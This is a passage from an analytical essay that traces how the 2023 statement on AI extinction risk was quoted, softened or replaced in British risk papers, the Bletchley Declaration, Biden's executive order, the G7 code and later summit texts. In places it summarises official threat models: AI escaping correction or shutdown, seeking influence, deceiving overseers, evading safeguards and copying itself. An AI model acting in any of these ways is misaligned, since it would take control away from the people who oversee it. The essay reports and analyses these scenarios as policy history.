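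Von der Leyen and Sunak quoted the same 22-word statement but took opposite approaches to law. They could do so because the statement included no remedy and both leaders had already settled their approach to regulation. The only new idea they shared was the scientific panel. Neither proposed measures that a government might take if extinction were its main worry, such as a power to halt the training of a dangerous model.

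### The British risk papers

The UK Government published three papers to accompany Sunak's speech. Its website dates the press release and one of the annexes to 25 October, but the release gives the publication date as "today (Thursday 26 October)". Sunak told his audience that the papers gave "a stark warning" and included an assessment by the intelligence services. A listener could easily have concluded that British intelligence had looked into human extinction.

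The UK Government's published intelligence-based paper, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, covers only about 18 months and doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. Its analysts expected AI to amplify existing threats more than create new ones. They ranked digital risks such as cyber-attacks and fraud as the most likely and most serious, whereas Sunak had begun with weapons. They thought the need for physical supplies would "almost certainly" continue to hold back sophisticated terrorist attacks. They also worried that "disproportionate public anxiety" could stop people from adopting useful technology, which may help explain Sunak's line about losing sleep.

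The UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The Office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if people misused it, controlled it badly or gave it the wrong aims. The paper also echoes the 2023 statement, which is in its reference list, by mentioning calls for governments to treat the matter as "a global priority". But an endnote defines existential risk as "a risk of human extinction or societal collapse", which is much broader than the statement's "extinction".

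The Office also described what would have to happen. An AI system would need to gain control over something with large effects, such as weapons or financial systems, and then be able to use it while defeating human countermeasures. This could come about in several ways:

- A highly capable system pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and nobody can correct it or switch it off.
- One company gets so far ahead that its model controls many key systems, which then fail together.
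- People gradually hand over critical systems they don't fully understand until they can no longer take them back.

The last of these could happen without a hostile machine or a sudden takeover. Sunak's phrase about losing control to "super intelligence" mainly brings to mind the first.

According to the Office, many experts considered an existential threat "highly unlikely". The paper reproduces the scale that British intelligence analysts use for such phrases, on which "highly unlikely" means a chance of 10 to 20 per cent. That would be a very high probability for the end of humanity, and it probably wasn't the intended meaning. The phrase reports the opinions of outside experts, and elsewhere the paper describes the same view as "very low likelihood". Even so, readers of an official document can get very different impressions of a risk depending on how they interpret "highly unlikely".

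The main discussion paper, the UK Government's *Frontier AI*, uses more cautious wording. Its main text describes loss of control that "could be permanent and catastrophic", and a footnote to that sentence quotes the 2023 statement word for word, adding that the signatories included the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and more than 100 AI professors. Later the paper calls the danger "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Its introduction describes the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits, which is nearly the opposite of what worried the signatories.

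Bengio, a signatory, reviewed this main paper, and so did Arvind Narayanan, who had argued in June that other harms from AI were more urgent. Having both as reviewers may explain some of the paper's balance. The main paper and the Office's paper both carry notes that they are not government policy.

The Office went further than the Prime Minister in reporting that most of the experts it spoke to agreed that reducing the risks would need "policy intervention". Its list of possible measures includes requiring companies to report when they train very large models and requiring safety assessments. On the day he published that list, Sunak declined to rush into such measures. The Office also cautioned that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient".

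### How the British press told it

Newspapers removed most of Sunak's hedging. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) presents the claim in its headline as Sunak's own warning and says he "agreed" with the experts. He may have said so at the press conference, but the word is not in the speech. The article also replaces part of his passage on loss of control, including the words "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", with an ellipsis. It does report that he didn't want to be alarmist.

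City AM's *No10*, a report on the risk papers, presented the Government Office for Science's finding as an admission by Downing Street that it could not rule out an existential threat. It also attributed the judgement "highly unlikely" to the Office's own experts, although the Office had attributed it to "many experts" in general. Together, these small changes attributed the warning to the British state instead of outside scientists, which the government's disclaimers had tried to prevent.

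Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* for The Spectator, focused more on the politics. Heale thought the nickname "Dr Doom" suited Sunak at certain points in the speech. Some people in Downing Street thought Sunak could gain politically from being more fluent about technology than his rivals, and Heale saw him embracing the role of a teller of "hard truths". The speech fits that strategy, repeatedly contrasting the right thing with the easy thing. This doesn't make the concern insincere, since a politician can believe in a risk and also enjoy being seen to face it.

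Some of the coverage was about the invitation to China and had little to do with extinction. The Independent reported that Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, said she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation.

### Did the companies shape the message?

Sunak had told the country to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously because "so many of the biggest developers" did. His critics saw this reliance on developers as the problem, and they made several accusations.

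On 25 October, also at the Royal Society, a panel argued that the emphasis on existential risk was drawing attention away from harms that were already happening. Computer Weekly's report on the event cited the £100 million taskforce as an example of this emphasis, because it focused on systems that might threaten public safety and global security. One of the speakers was Ben Brooks, head of policy at the AI company Stability AI. His presence suggests that the industry was not united in wanting existential risk on the agenda, since companies outside the leading laboratories could lose from a debate centred on those laboratories' models and fears.

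Others thought that listening to company heads had distorted the debate about regulation. *The Guardian* published this case on 31 October, and EPIC, an American privacy group, carried an extract as *How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business* (2023). In it, EPIC lawyer Calli Schroeder said a disproportionate focus on tech leaders' perspectives had allowed the idea to take root that governments must choose between protecting consumers and encouraging innovation. Sunak expressed something close to that idea in his speech when he spoke of a "presumption to encourage" innovation and "not stifle it".

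A more sweeping charge came from spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), which claimed that "the weirdos have captured Westminster", meaning effective altruists, longtermists and related movements concerned with humanity's distant future. It traced their respectability to rich donors such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. The article is a polemic and proves less than it claims. Donations can explain why a group of researchers exists and has good offices, but showing capture would require evidence of a decision that ministers made differently because of the donations.

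The critics' best evidence came from a paper by the UK Government's scientists, published with Sunak's speech. The scientists pointed out that many of the experts who predicted that human-level AI would arrive soon had a commercial interest in it. Companies need investors and users to believe that their models are powerful, and the scientists judged these incentives "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. They also saw a danger in a few companies having "disproportionate influence" over their own regulation. Sunak did not mention these concerns when he cited the developers' warnings as a reason to act.

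The Office had relied on those companies too. Seven of the roughly 50 people it thanked by name worked at Google DeepMind, including Hassabis, though it also thanked many independent academics. Sunak boasted that the leading companies had "trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". No British law required them to give that access. A government that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid annoying them, and the companies seem more likely to have gained influence this way than through a quotation in a speech. This is an inference, because nobody has shown that they asked for anything in return.

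One decent reply to the charge of commercial motives is that they can't explain the more than 100 professors who signed, or Bengio, who had also called for a pause that the companies did not want. Another is that businesses did not simply want a hands-off policy. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* reported that firms across the sector had been asking for clarity and oversight.

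Von der Leyen cited the same developers and used their warning to press for a binding law, so quoting company heads doesn't by itself lead to soft regulation. Because the EU had chosen its law years earlier, her speech is only weak evidence against the idea that repeating the warning meant adopting a particular policy. The evidence indicates that the heads of a few companies had unusual access to Sunak and that he treated their warning as authoritative without mentioning their interests, but it doesn't establish capture.

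Some observers thought the gains outweighed all this. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, acknowledged the complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus" but gave Sunak credit for attempting global leadership. Chace, in *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety deserves two and a half*, repeated a joke from the Labour opposition that the Prime Minister was using the summit to look for his next job, but argued that no country's leader had raised the question before and that this would be the lasting legacy. That may be strictly right, but von der Leyen and Guterres, neither of whom leads a country, had both raised it before Sunak.

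Labour's more serious objection was that the government had still made no concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, the party's technology spokesman, therefore asked Sunak to "back up his words".

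## The Bletchley Declaration and the change from "extinction" to "catastrophic harm"

Six days after Sunak read the 2023 statement aloud in London, 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They published it on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit at Bletchley Park. The declaration does not contain the words "extinction", "existential", "pandemic" or "nuclear".

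The drafting evidence is thin, but it weighs against the idea that Britain asked for "extinction" and another country, probably China, refused.

### The two texts compared

The 2023 statement and the Declaration share a few words but use them differently. The 2023 signatories used "alongside" to list AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The governments wrote, "Alongside these opportunities, AI also poses significant risks", which sets AI's risks beside its benefits and does not compare AI with other dangers. The verb "mitigate" appears once in the Declaration, where the governments encourage developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". The governments described their own role in dealing with frontier AI with the verbs "identify, understand and as appropriate act".

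The Declaration's warning of catastrophe applies only to frontier AI, whereas "from AI" in the 2023 statement could mean any AI. The governments defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some specialised systems that could cause harm.

The nearest equivalent to "global priority" is "especially urgent", which the governments applied to "deepening our understanding" of the potentially catastrophic risks and of possible actions against them. One paragraph earlier, they had affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing" issues such as human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. Read literally, the declaration puts more urgency on addressing everyday harms than on addressing potentially catastrophic ones.

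Unlike the 2023 statement, which gives no cause of extinction, the Declaration names two sources of risk: intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want, and many of the 2023 signatories worried most about failures of alignment. The governments were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation.

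### What "catastrophic" covers and what it leaves out

"Catastrophic harm" is a broader term than "extinction." It covers an engineered disease that kills ten million people or a cyber-attack that shuts down a country's hospitals for weeks, though neither would come close to ending humanity. It also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of AI systems.

Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, was thinking of the smaller disasters. A week after the summit, he described the Declaration to MPs and gave the example of AI helping a terrorist make a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He added that the Declaration also dealt with harms to society.

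The Declaration's phrase includes extinction but omits the claim that everyone could die, leaving nobody to rebuild and no later generations. People who rank extinction far above other disasters usually do so for that reason, since a world that loses a tenth of its population can recover. A government might also hope that a catastrophe short of extinction would happen in another country.

"Catastrophe" also suggests a sudden event. The UK Government's scientists had just described how people might gradually hand control of critical systems to AI until they could no longer take it back. If that ended in extinction, people might not recognize it as a catastrophe until very late.

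### How the governments reached this wording

Bloomberg obtained a draft dated 16 October. Milligan and Deutsch quoted enough of the draft and the papers circulated with it to allow a comparison with the final text.

| Subject | Draft and accompanying papers | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | "Significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source | "The most dangerous capabilities" | "The most significant capabilities" |
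| Control | AI "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Importance of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks" |
| Developers' systems | "Potentially dangerous" | "Potentially harmful" |
| How people should develop and use AI | It "must be" safe and human-centric | It "should be" safe and human-centric |

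The negotiators removed every use of "dangerous" from the declaration, but the UK Government still wrote of "potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities" in its press release that day, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The government may have preferred the older wording or forgotten to update the release.

The change to the passage on control matters more, because the final wording could describe a software fault. The draft described AI systems that pursue influence for themselves, which is close to what Sunak called losing control to "super intelligence".

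However, the draft already used "catastrophic", and none of the quoted passages contains "extinction". Milligan and Deutsch reported that Britain was the country pushing for "catastrophic harm". British officials therefore most likely chose the milder word themselves before other governments began negotiating, though earlier drafts may have differed and Bloomberg did not print the whole text. The officials may have expected objections, or they may have thought extinction too speculative for such a document, since their own discussion paper had treated even loss of control as hypothetical.

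The timing of Sunak's speech looks a little odd. Officials hoped to settle the Declaration's wording by 25 October, the day before he spoke. If they did, Sunak quoted the extinction warning after his negotiators had finished a text without it.

No published account shows which government asked for which change. When MPs asked Clifford what had been hardest to agree, he declined to describe the negotiations but named three unresolved subjects:

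- whether developers should release powerful models openly for anyone to use and modify
- whether "safety" should include bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects
- what the many countries that only use AI should get from the few that make it.

He also said that the definition of frontier AI had been contentious, but he didn't mention any dispute over whether AI could cause extinction. Two of his three subjects are reflected in the Declaration, in its paragraph on fairness and privacy and in its support for "development-orientated approaches". The governments left out the third, open release.

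Some evidence suggests that China would have tolerated stronger language. In *Matt Clifford*, a 2024 ChinaTalk interview, Clifford said that talking to Beijing about AI safety had felt like "pushing on an open door". Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI briefed his team on self-replicating AI and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in much the same terms that Western researchers use. Meyer (2023) reported in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* that Chinese academics at the summit had signed a separate, stricter statement that named an "existential risk to humanity". Academics don't speak for their government, and Clifford had reason to present his own diplomacy as a success. Even so, nobody has produced as much evidence for the theory that China vetoed "extinction".

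The European Commission also wanted the summit's approach to cover advanced systems escaping control, along with misuse in cyber-attacks, partly to match EU law.

Clifford told ChinaTalk that he had always expected the part of the agreement that included every country to be "thin". Its purpose was to start a conversation while China felt behind in AI and had a reason to talk. He doubted the same text would have been possible six months later, once China had regained its confidence. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, thought Bletchley had been an easy case, because countries can call a new technology important without committing to anything.

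*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an article co-written by a member of the UN's new advisory body on AI, argues that many countries find it easier to agree on vague, long-term risks than on present ones. That may explain how the United States and China could both sign a warning about catastrophe that contained no accusation against either. It doesn't explain why the declaration leaves out extinction, which is at least as vague and distant a risk.

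### Is the Declaration an echo?

The Declaration shows none of the usual signs of repeating the 2023 statement. It doesn't use the phrases "risk of extinction from AI" or "societal-scale risks", name the Center for AI Safety, or mention any warning from scientists or company heads. Its word "catastrophic" was already established in official writing about rare disasters before 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who had hoped for strong language gave the wording a B+ but noted that it didn't even allude directly to an AI takeover or to everyone dying.

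The argument that the Declaration echoes the extinction statement depends on who drafted the Declaration. Sunak had cited the warning from AI's "creators" on the day his government announced the summit. His officials then quoted the statement in their discussion paper for the summit, in a footnote to a warning that loss of control could be catastrophic. The Declaration also links control with catastrophe. The officials who prepared the summit clearly knew the statement and thought it relevant to the risk of losing control.

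The British drafters probably substituted "catastrophic harm" for "extinction". But nothing suggests that officials in Brazil or Rwanda had the 22-word statement from 2023 in mind when they approved the draft. For most of the governments, "catastrophic harm" is better read as separate language that Britain offered and they found acceptable, so it would be wrong to count the Declaration as 29 endorsements of the 2023 statement.

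### What the governments promised

When an MP asked whether the Declaration was binding, Clifford called it "the sense of the countries" and said it created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement. Governments can still make political promises in such a text, and the Declaration's verbs show where they did.

"Affirm", "recognise", "note" and "welcome" express views. The governments affirmed, for example, that developers of unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. "Encourage" puts the work on others: it asks "all relevant actors" for "context-appropriate transparency", which leaves a company free to decide what its context requires. "Resolve", which appears four times, is the strongest verb that the governments applied to themselves. Together with their agenda for frontier AI, it produces these promises:

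- to work together, through existing forums, towards AI that is safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible
- to intensify cooperation on the risks of frontier AI and bring in more countries
- to identify risks of shared concern and build a shared scientific understanding of them
- to build their own "risk-based policies", including testing tools and public-sector expertise, while recognising that national approaches may differ
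- to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
- to keep up a global dialogue and continue safety research.

The governments also wrote that they "look forward to meeting again in 2024", the only date the Declaration gives for any future action. They promised no money and appointed nobody to check on progress. The research network is the most concrete item on the list because an outsider could later check whether it existed, but the governments did not say who would build it or how big it would be.

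"As appropriate" or "where appropriate" appears five times in the Declaration. The phrase matters most in the promise to cooperate on frontier AI, where the governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", because it qualifies only "act". The governments promised unconditionally to study a potential catastrophe but left themselves free to decide whether to act on it. In the summit chair's statement, the UK Government likewise described the Declaration as committing countries to collaborate further on a shared understanding of the risks.

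Two side agreements at the summit were firmer. All 28 countries agreed to have a *State of the Science* report, chaired by Bengio, ready before the next summit. A smaller group of like-minded governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading developers that governments would help test new models for extreme risks before release. Clifford called the testing agreement a huge step forward but conceded that the parties could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

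### Pandemics and nuclear war become weapons

Between 30 October and 1 November, President Biden also signed an executive order on AI, the G7 leaders issued principles and a code of conduct for developers, and US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London. The 2023 extinction statement had mentioned pandemics and nuclear war only as comparisons, but that week's texts described biological and nuclear weapons as things AI could help somebody make.

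Biden's order, published in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), shows the change most clearly because it turns the danger into a legal definition. A "dual-use foundation model" is a large, general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of how:

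- by making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- by enabling powerful cyber-attacks through automated discovery of software flaws
- by evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training, security and safety test results. Until officials set better criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Biden's officials evidently thought a much smaller model could be dangerous if it was trained on enough biological data.

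A separate part of the order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make these weapons. The Department of Defense had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The White House science office had 180 days to produce a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and similar material, and agencies that fund biological research would then have to make its use a condition of funding. DNA screening would be worth having even without AI, so the pathway version fits easily into work that governments already do. The word "pandemic" occurs in this part of the order only in the name of a White House office.

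The order was far firmer than the Declaration about who must act, what they must do and by when, and it had legal force. It was also easier to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025.

On the day Biden signed his order, the G7 leaders welcomed two documents in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). The shorter one, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, sets out eleven general principles without mentioning catastrophe or any particular weapon. The longer one, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, follows the same principles but adds a list of risks for developers to consider "as appropriate". Chemical, biological, radiological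 and nuclear risks come first, because AI might "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors". The American order uses almost the same phrase, and the order and the code probably have a common source, since the United States belongs to the G7 and both texts appeared on the same day.

The G7 list also includes models that make copies of themselves, and events that set off a chain reaction. The governments described the possible reach of such a chain reaction as "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", which is far short of extinction. The code is voluntary, and the governments promised to develop proposals for monitoring whether organisations followed it.

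Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* nevertheless took the code as a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may pose an existential risk similar to nuclear war. This confuses that view with the G7 governments' concern that AI might help someone obtain a nuclear weapon. A person could share that concern and still think AI itself much less dangerous than nuclear war.

Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, kept the word "existential" but changed its meaning. Speaking at the US Embassy on the day of the Declaration, she described huge cyber-attacks and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often call these existential threats because they could endanger humanity's existence. Her bio-weapons example does not fit that description, since a weapon that killed ten million people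 would leave more than 99 per cent of humanity alive. She did not mention AI escaping human control.

Harris then turned to people whom AI was already harming. She asked whether it was not existential for an older man when a faulty algorithm removed him from his healthcare plan, for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with deepfake photographs, or for a young father's family when biased facial recognition put him in prison. Finally, she suggested that disinformation was existential for democracy. In most of these examples, "existential" means ruinous for the person harmed. She wanted a definition of AI safety that covered the "full spectrum" of risk. In a background note for reporters, which The American Presidency Project (2023) reproduces, a White House official described the extreme end of that spectrum as "potentially catastrophic risks", replacing "extinction" with "catastrophic"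 as at Bletchley.

| Text | Biological danger | Nuclear danger | Control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | Pandemics, as a comparison | Nuclear war, as a comparison | Not mentioned |
| Bletchley Declaration | Biotechnology, as an area of concern | Not mentioned | "Unintended issues of control" |
| Harris's speech | AI-designed weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| US executive order | Easier weapons-making; DNA screening | Easier weapons-making | Models that deceive their overseers |
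| G7 code | Easier weapons-making | Easier weapons-making | Models that copy themselves |

Naming specific pathways to harm has a practical advantage. Testers can check whether a model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen, and a government can write that test into a rule. The 2023 statement's comparison with nuclear war offers no similar test. But the named pathways usually involve people who intend harm, so a government could stop every terrorist and still face the problem that worried many of the 2023 signatories, AI systems acting beyond human control. The drafters in Washington and the G7 did include that problem, as one item on a list.

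The comparisons also changed. The 2023 statement compared AI risk to pandemics, which mostly start naturally, and nuclear war, which is mainly a danger between states. The new texts are about people outside governments, or people with little expertise, getting hold of weapons.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Harris's examples addressed an objection critics had been making since the summer, that attention to extinction comes at the expense of people whom AI is harming now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that made this objection: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee later took a milder view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and a possible distraction,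 but accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophe. The article also argues that a focus on extinction suits wealthy countries, while places such as Kenya have already suffered from online misinformation.

The objection could mean that the public stops caring about present harms or that governments spend less effort on them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, running three online experiments with 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

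The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

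The existential headlines did what one would expect to fears of catastrophe. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction objection were right, they should also have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. Their effects on those ratings, compared with the control group, were mixed:

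| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (adjusted P below 0.01) | +0.12 (adjusted P 0.22) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (adjusted P 0.051) | +0.11 (adjusted P 0.67) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (adjusted P 0.37) | +0.07 (adjusted P 0.71) |

The P values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. The drop of 0.42 in perceived impact is the study's best evidence for distraction, but its P value was just above 0.05, the conventional cutoff for significance. The drop disappeared in the larger third experiment, although that experiment had no British participants. Every group in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

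These results are evidence against the idea that a frightening headline about extinction makes people care less about biased algorithms. They don't show that this never happens, and the paper's title is stronger than its conclusion that there was no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. The participants had also lived through a year of extinction headlines before the experiments began, so five more may not have changed their views much.

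Extinction talk may be a weak way to get the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced sustained public engagement. They argue that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, work better, and support this with a test of messages on 1,063 people. Campaigners who want action on extinction have more reason to worry about this than about the objection that extinction talk is a distraction.

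None of this settles whether governments are distracted, because people filling in a survey can rate every danger highly, while a minister who assigns an official to one problem has one fewer for the others. The texts of that week give mixed evidence. Biden's order dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and privacy as well as weapons. The governments at Bletchley called present harms urgent but set out a detailed agenda only for frontier AI. This is roughly what the critics had feared, though frontier AI was the subject of the summit.

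The British officials rejected the criticism. Emran Mian, a senior civil servant who gave evidence with Clifford, told MPs that the split between people worried about present risks and those worried about existential risks was "massively oversold". Clifford said that one summit session had covered bias and included a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. He called the question of whether this was a safety problem "semantics", but expected "fierce international debate" about it.

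## Summit declarations from Seoul to New Delhi, 2024 to early 2026

Governments used the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, but not in the four joint texts they published at the later summits in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). In those texts, only the ministers who met in Seoul named dangers that could kill people on a large scale, and they called the risks "severe".

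The table shows how often seven terms appear in each declaration. The Seoul text is from the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Paris text is from the copy released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi text is from the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The last row compares each list of signatories with the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley.

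| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signatories | 28 countries, EU | 10 countries, EU | 27 countries, EU | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 87 countries, EU, a UN farming fund |
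| Bletchley countries missing | None | 18, including China and India | Brazil, China, Ireland | Britain, Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United States | Nigeria, Türkiye |

A word search misses ideas that negotiators expressed in other terms. Bletchley's "issues of control" and the Seoul ministers' phrase about systems that "evade human oversight" both come close to describing loss of control. The ministers also reaffirmed UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, so their statement covers nuclear weapons by reference. The Paris and New Delhi texts don't express these ideas in other words. "Risks" occurs once in the Paris statement, in a line about the integrity of information, and the New Delhi declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety".

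None of the four later texts repeats the 2023 statement. They don't quote it, mention its signatories or rank AI against any other danger.

### Seoul and the meaning of "severe"

Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. The leaders named no particular danger, referring instead to a "broad spectrum of opportunities and challenges", and called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". Safety had been the main subject at Bletchley, and the agenda began to widen in Seoul, as GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* also observed.

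The ministers were much more specific. They wrote that "severe risks" could come from a model able to do either of these things:

- "meaningfully assist" non-state groups in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them
- evade human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission.

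"Severe" sounds milder than "catastrophic", and the ministers didn't say how much harm would qualify. A chemical attack on one railway station might well do so. But the Seoul text is much easier to test a model against than the Bletchley declaration, in which governments linked catastrophe to "the most significant capabilities" of frontier AI without specifying them. Using the Seoul text, an official could ask novices to plan an attack with and without the model's help and compare how far each group got. "Meaningfully" even suggests a rough threshold, because it seems to exclude help that anyone could find in a library.

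The ministers also wrote that a "capability or propensity" to evade oversight could pose a severe risk. The Bletchley Declaration does not distinguish between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model might be able to deceive its testers but almost never try, or it might try often and do it badly, so testers need different experiments to measure capability and propensity.

This passage revived an idea that negotiators had cut from the Bletchley draft, that AI systems might themselves act to reduce human control. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* noted that China was not among the signatories this time. China may have been the obstacle at Bletchley, but governments had also had six more months to study the problem and an interim version of Bengio's scientific report to draw on.

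The ministers then said they would work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". The last three words mean that a model is judged by how dangerous it would be without its safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents only because its maker trained it to refuse would still count as dangerous. The governments also planned to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France.

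That pledge specifies who would act, what they would do and by when. It has no funding and no one to check progress, and the words "plan" and "ambition" allow for failure. It is still the most precise promise about extreme risks in the five texts.

Some accounts made the ministers' agreement in Seoul sound firmer than it was. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* had a headline about governments setting "red lines", which are limits that nobody may cross. The ministers had agreed to work out where risks become severe, but didn't say that anyone would have to stop building a model that went beyond that point. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* fairly reported that countries had signed up to developing proposals.

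### The United Nations texts of 2024

Two months before the Seoul summit, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution called *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* by consensus, without a vote. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders credited the resolution with having "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards". But its full title ends with "for sustainable development", so it presents AI as an opportunity for development, and safety as a quality that AI systems should have. This is closer to what governments later wrote in Paris and New Delhi than to a warning.

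The Global Digital Compact, which UN members agreed that September, covers digital technology in general. For AI, it set out a Global Dialogue on governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel. Von der Leyen and Sunak had both asked for a scientific panel in the same speeches where they quoted the extinction statement. The UN took up the idea, and the governments in Paris reaffirmed it without mentioning extinction.

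### How the Paris text changed the subject

The Seoul proposals on severe risks were due by the French summit, but the Paris statement doesn't mention them. Transformer's *Leaked* published an almost identical draft the week before the summit and noted that the thresholds were missing. Officials may have worked on them elsewhere.

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* sets out six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, good jobs and environmental sustainability. Its most concrete measures are a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on AI's effects on work. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and took note of "the voluntary commitments launched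 there".

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investment, and he announced more than €109 billion in investment. France brought in more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited its summit to 100 people from about 30 countries. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who ran the French summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them.

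Many governments had other reasons to welcome the change. The Paris statement addressed all three subjects that Clifford had described to MPs as unresolved after Bletchley. It favours open models where national rules allow them, mentions gender equality and human rights alongside safety, and calls for helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Because the statement was partly a return to these unresolved subjects, the countries pressing for it weren't necessarily complacent about extreme risks.

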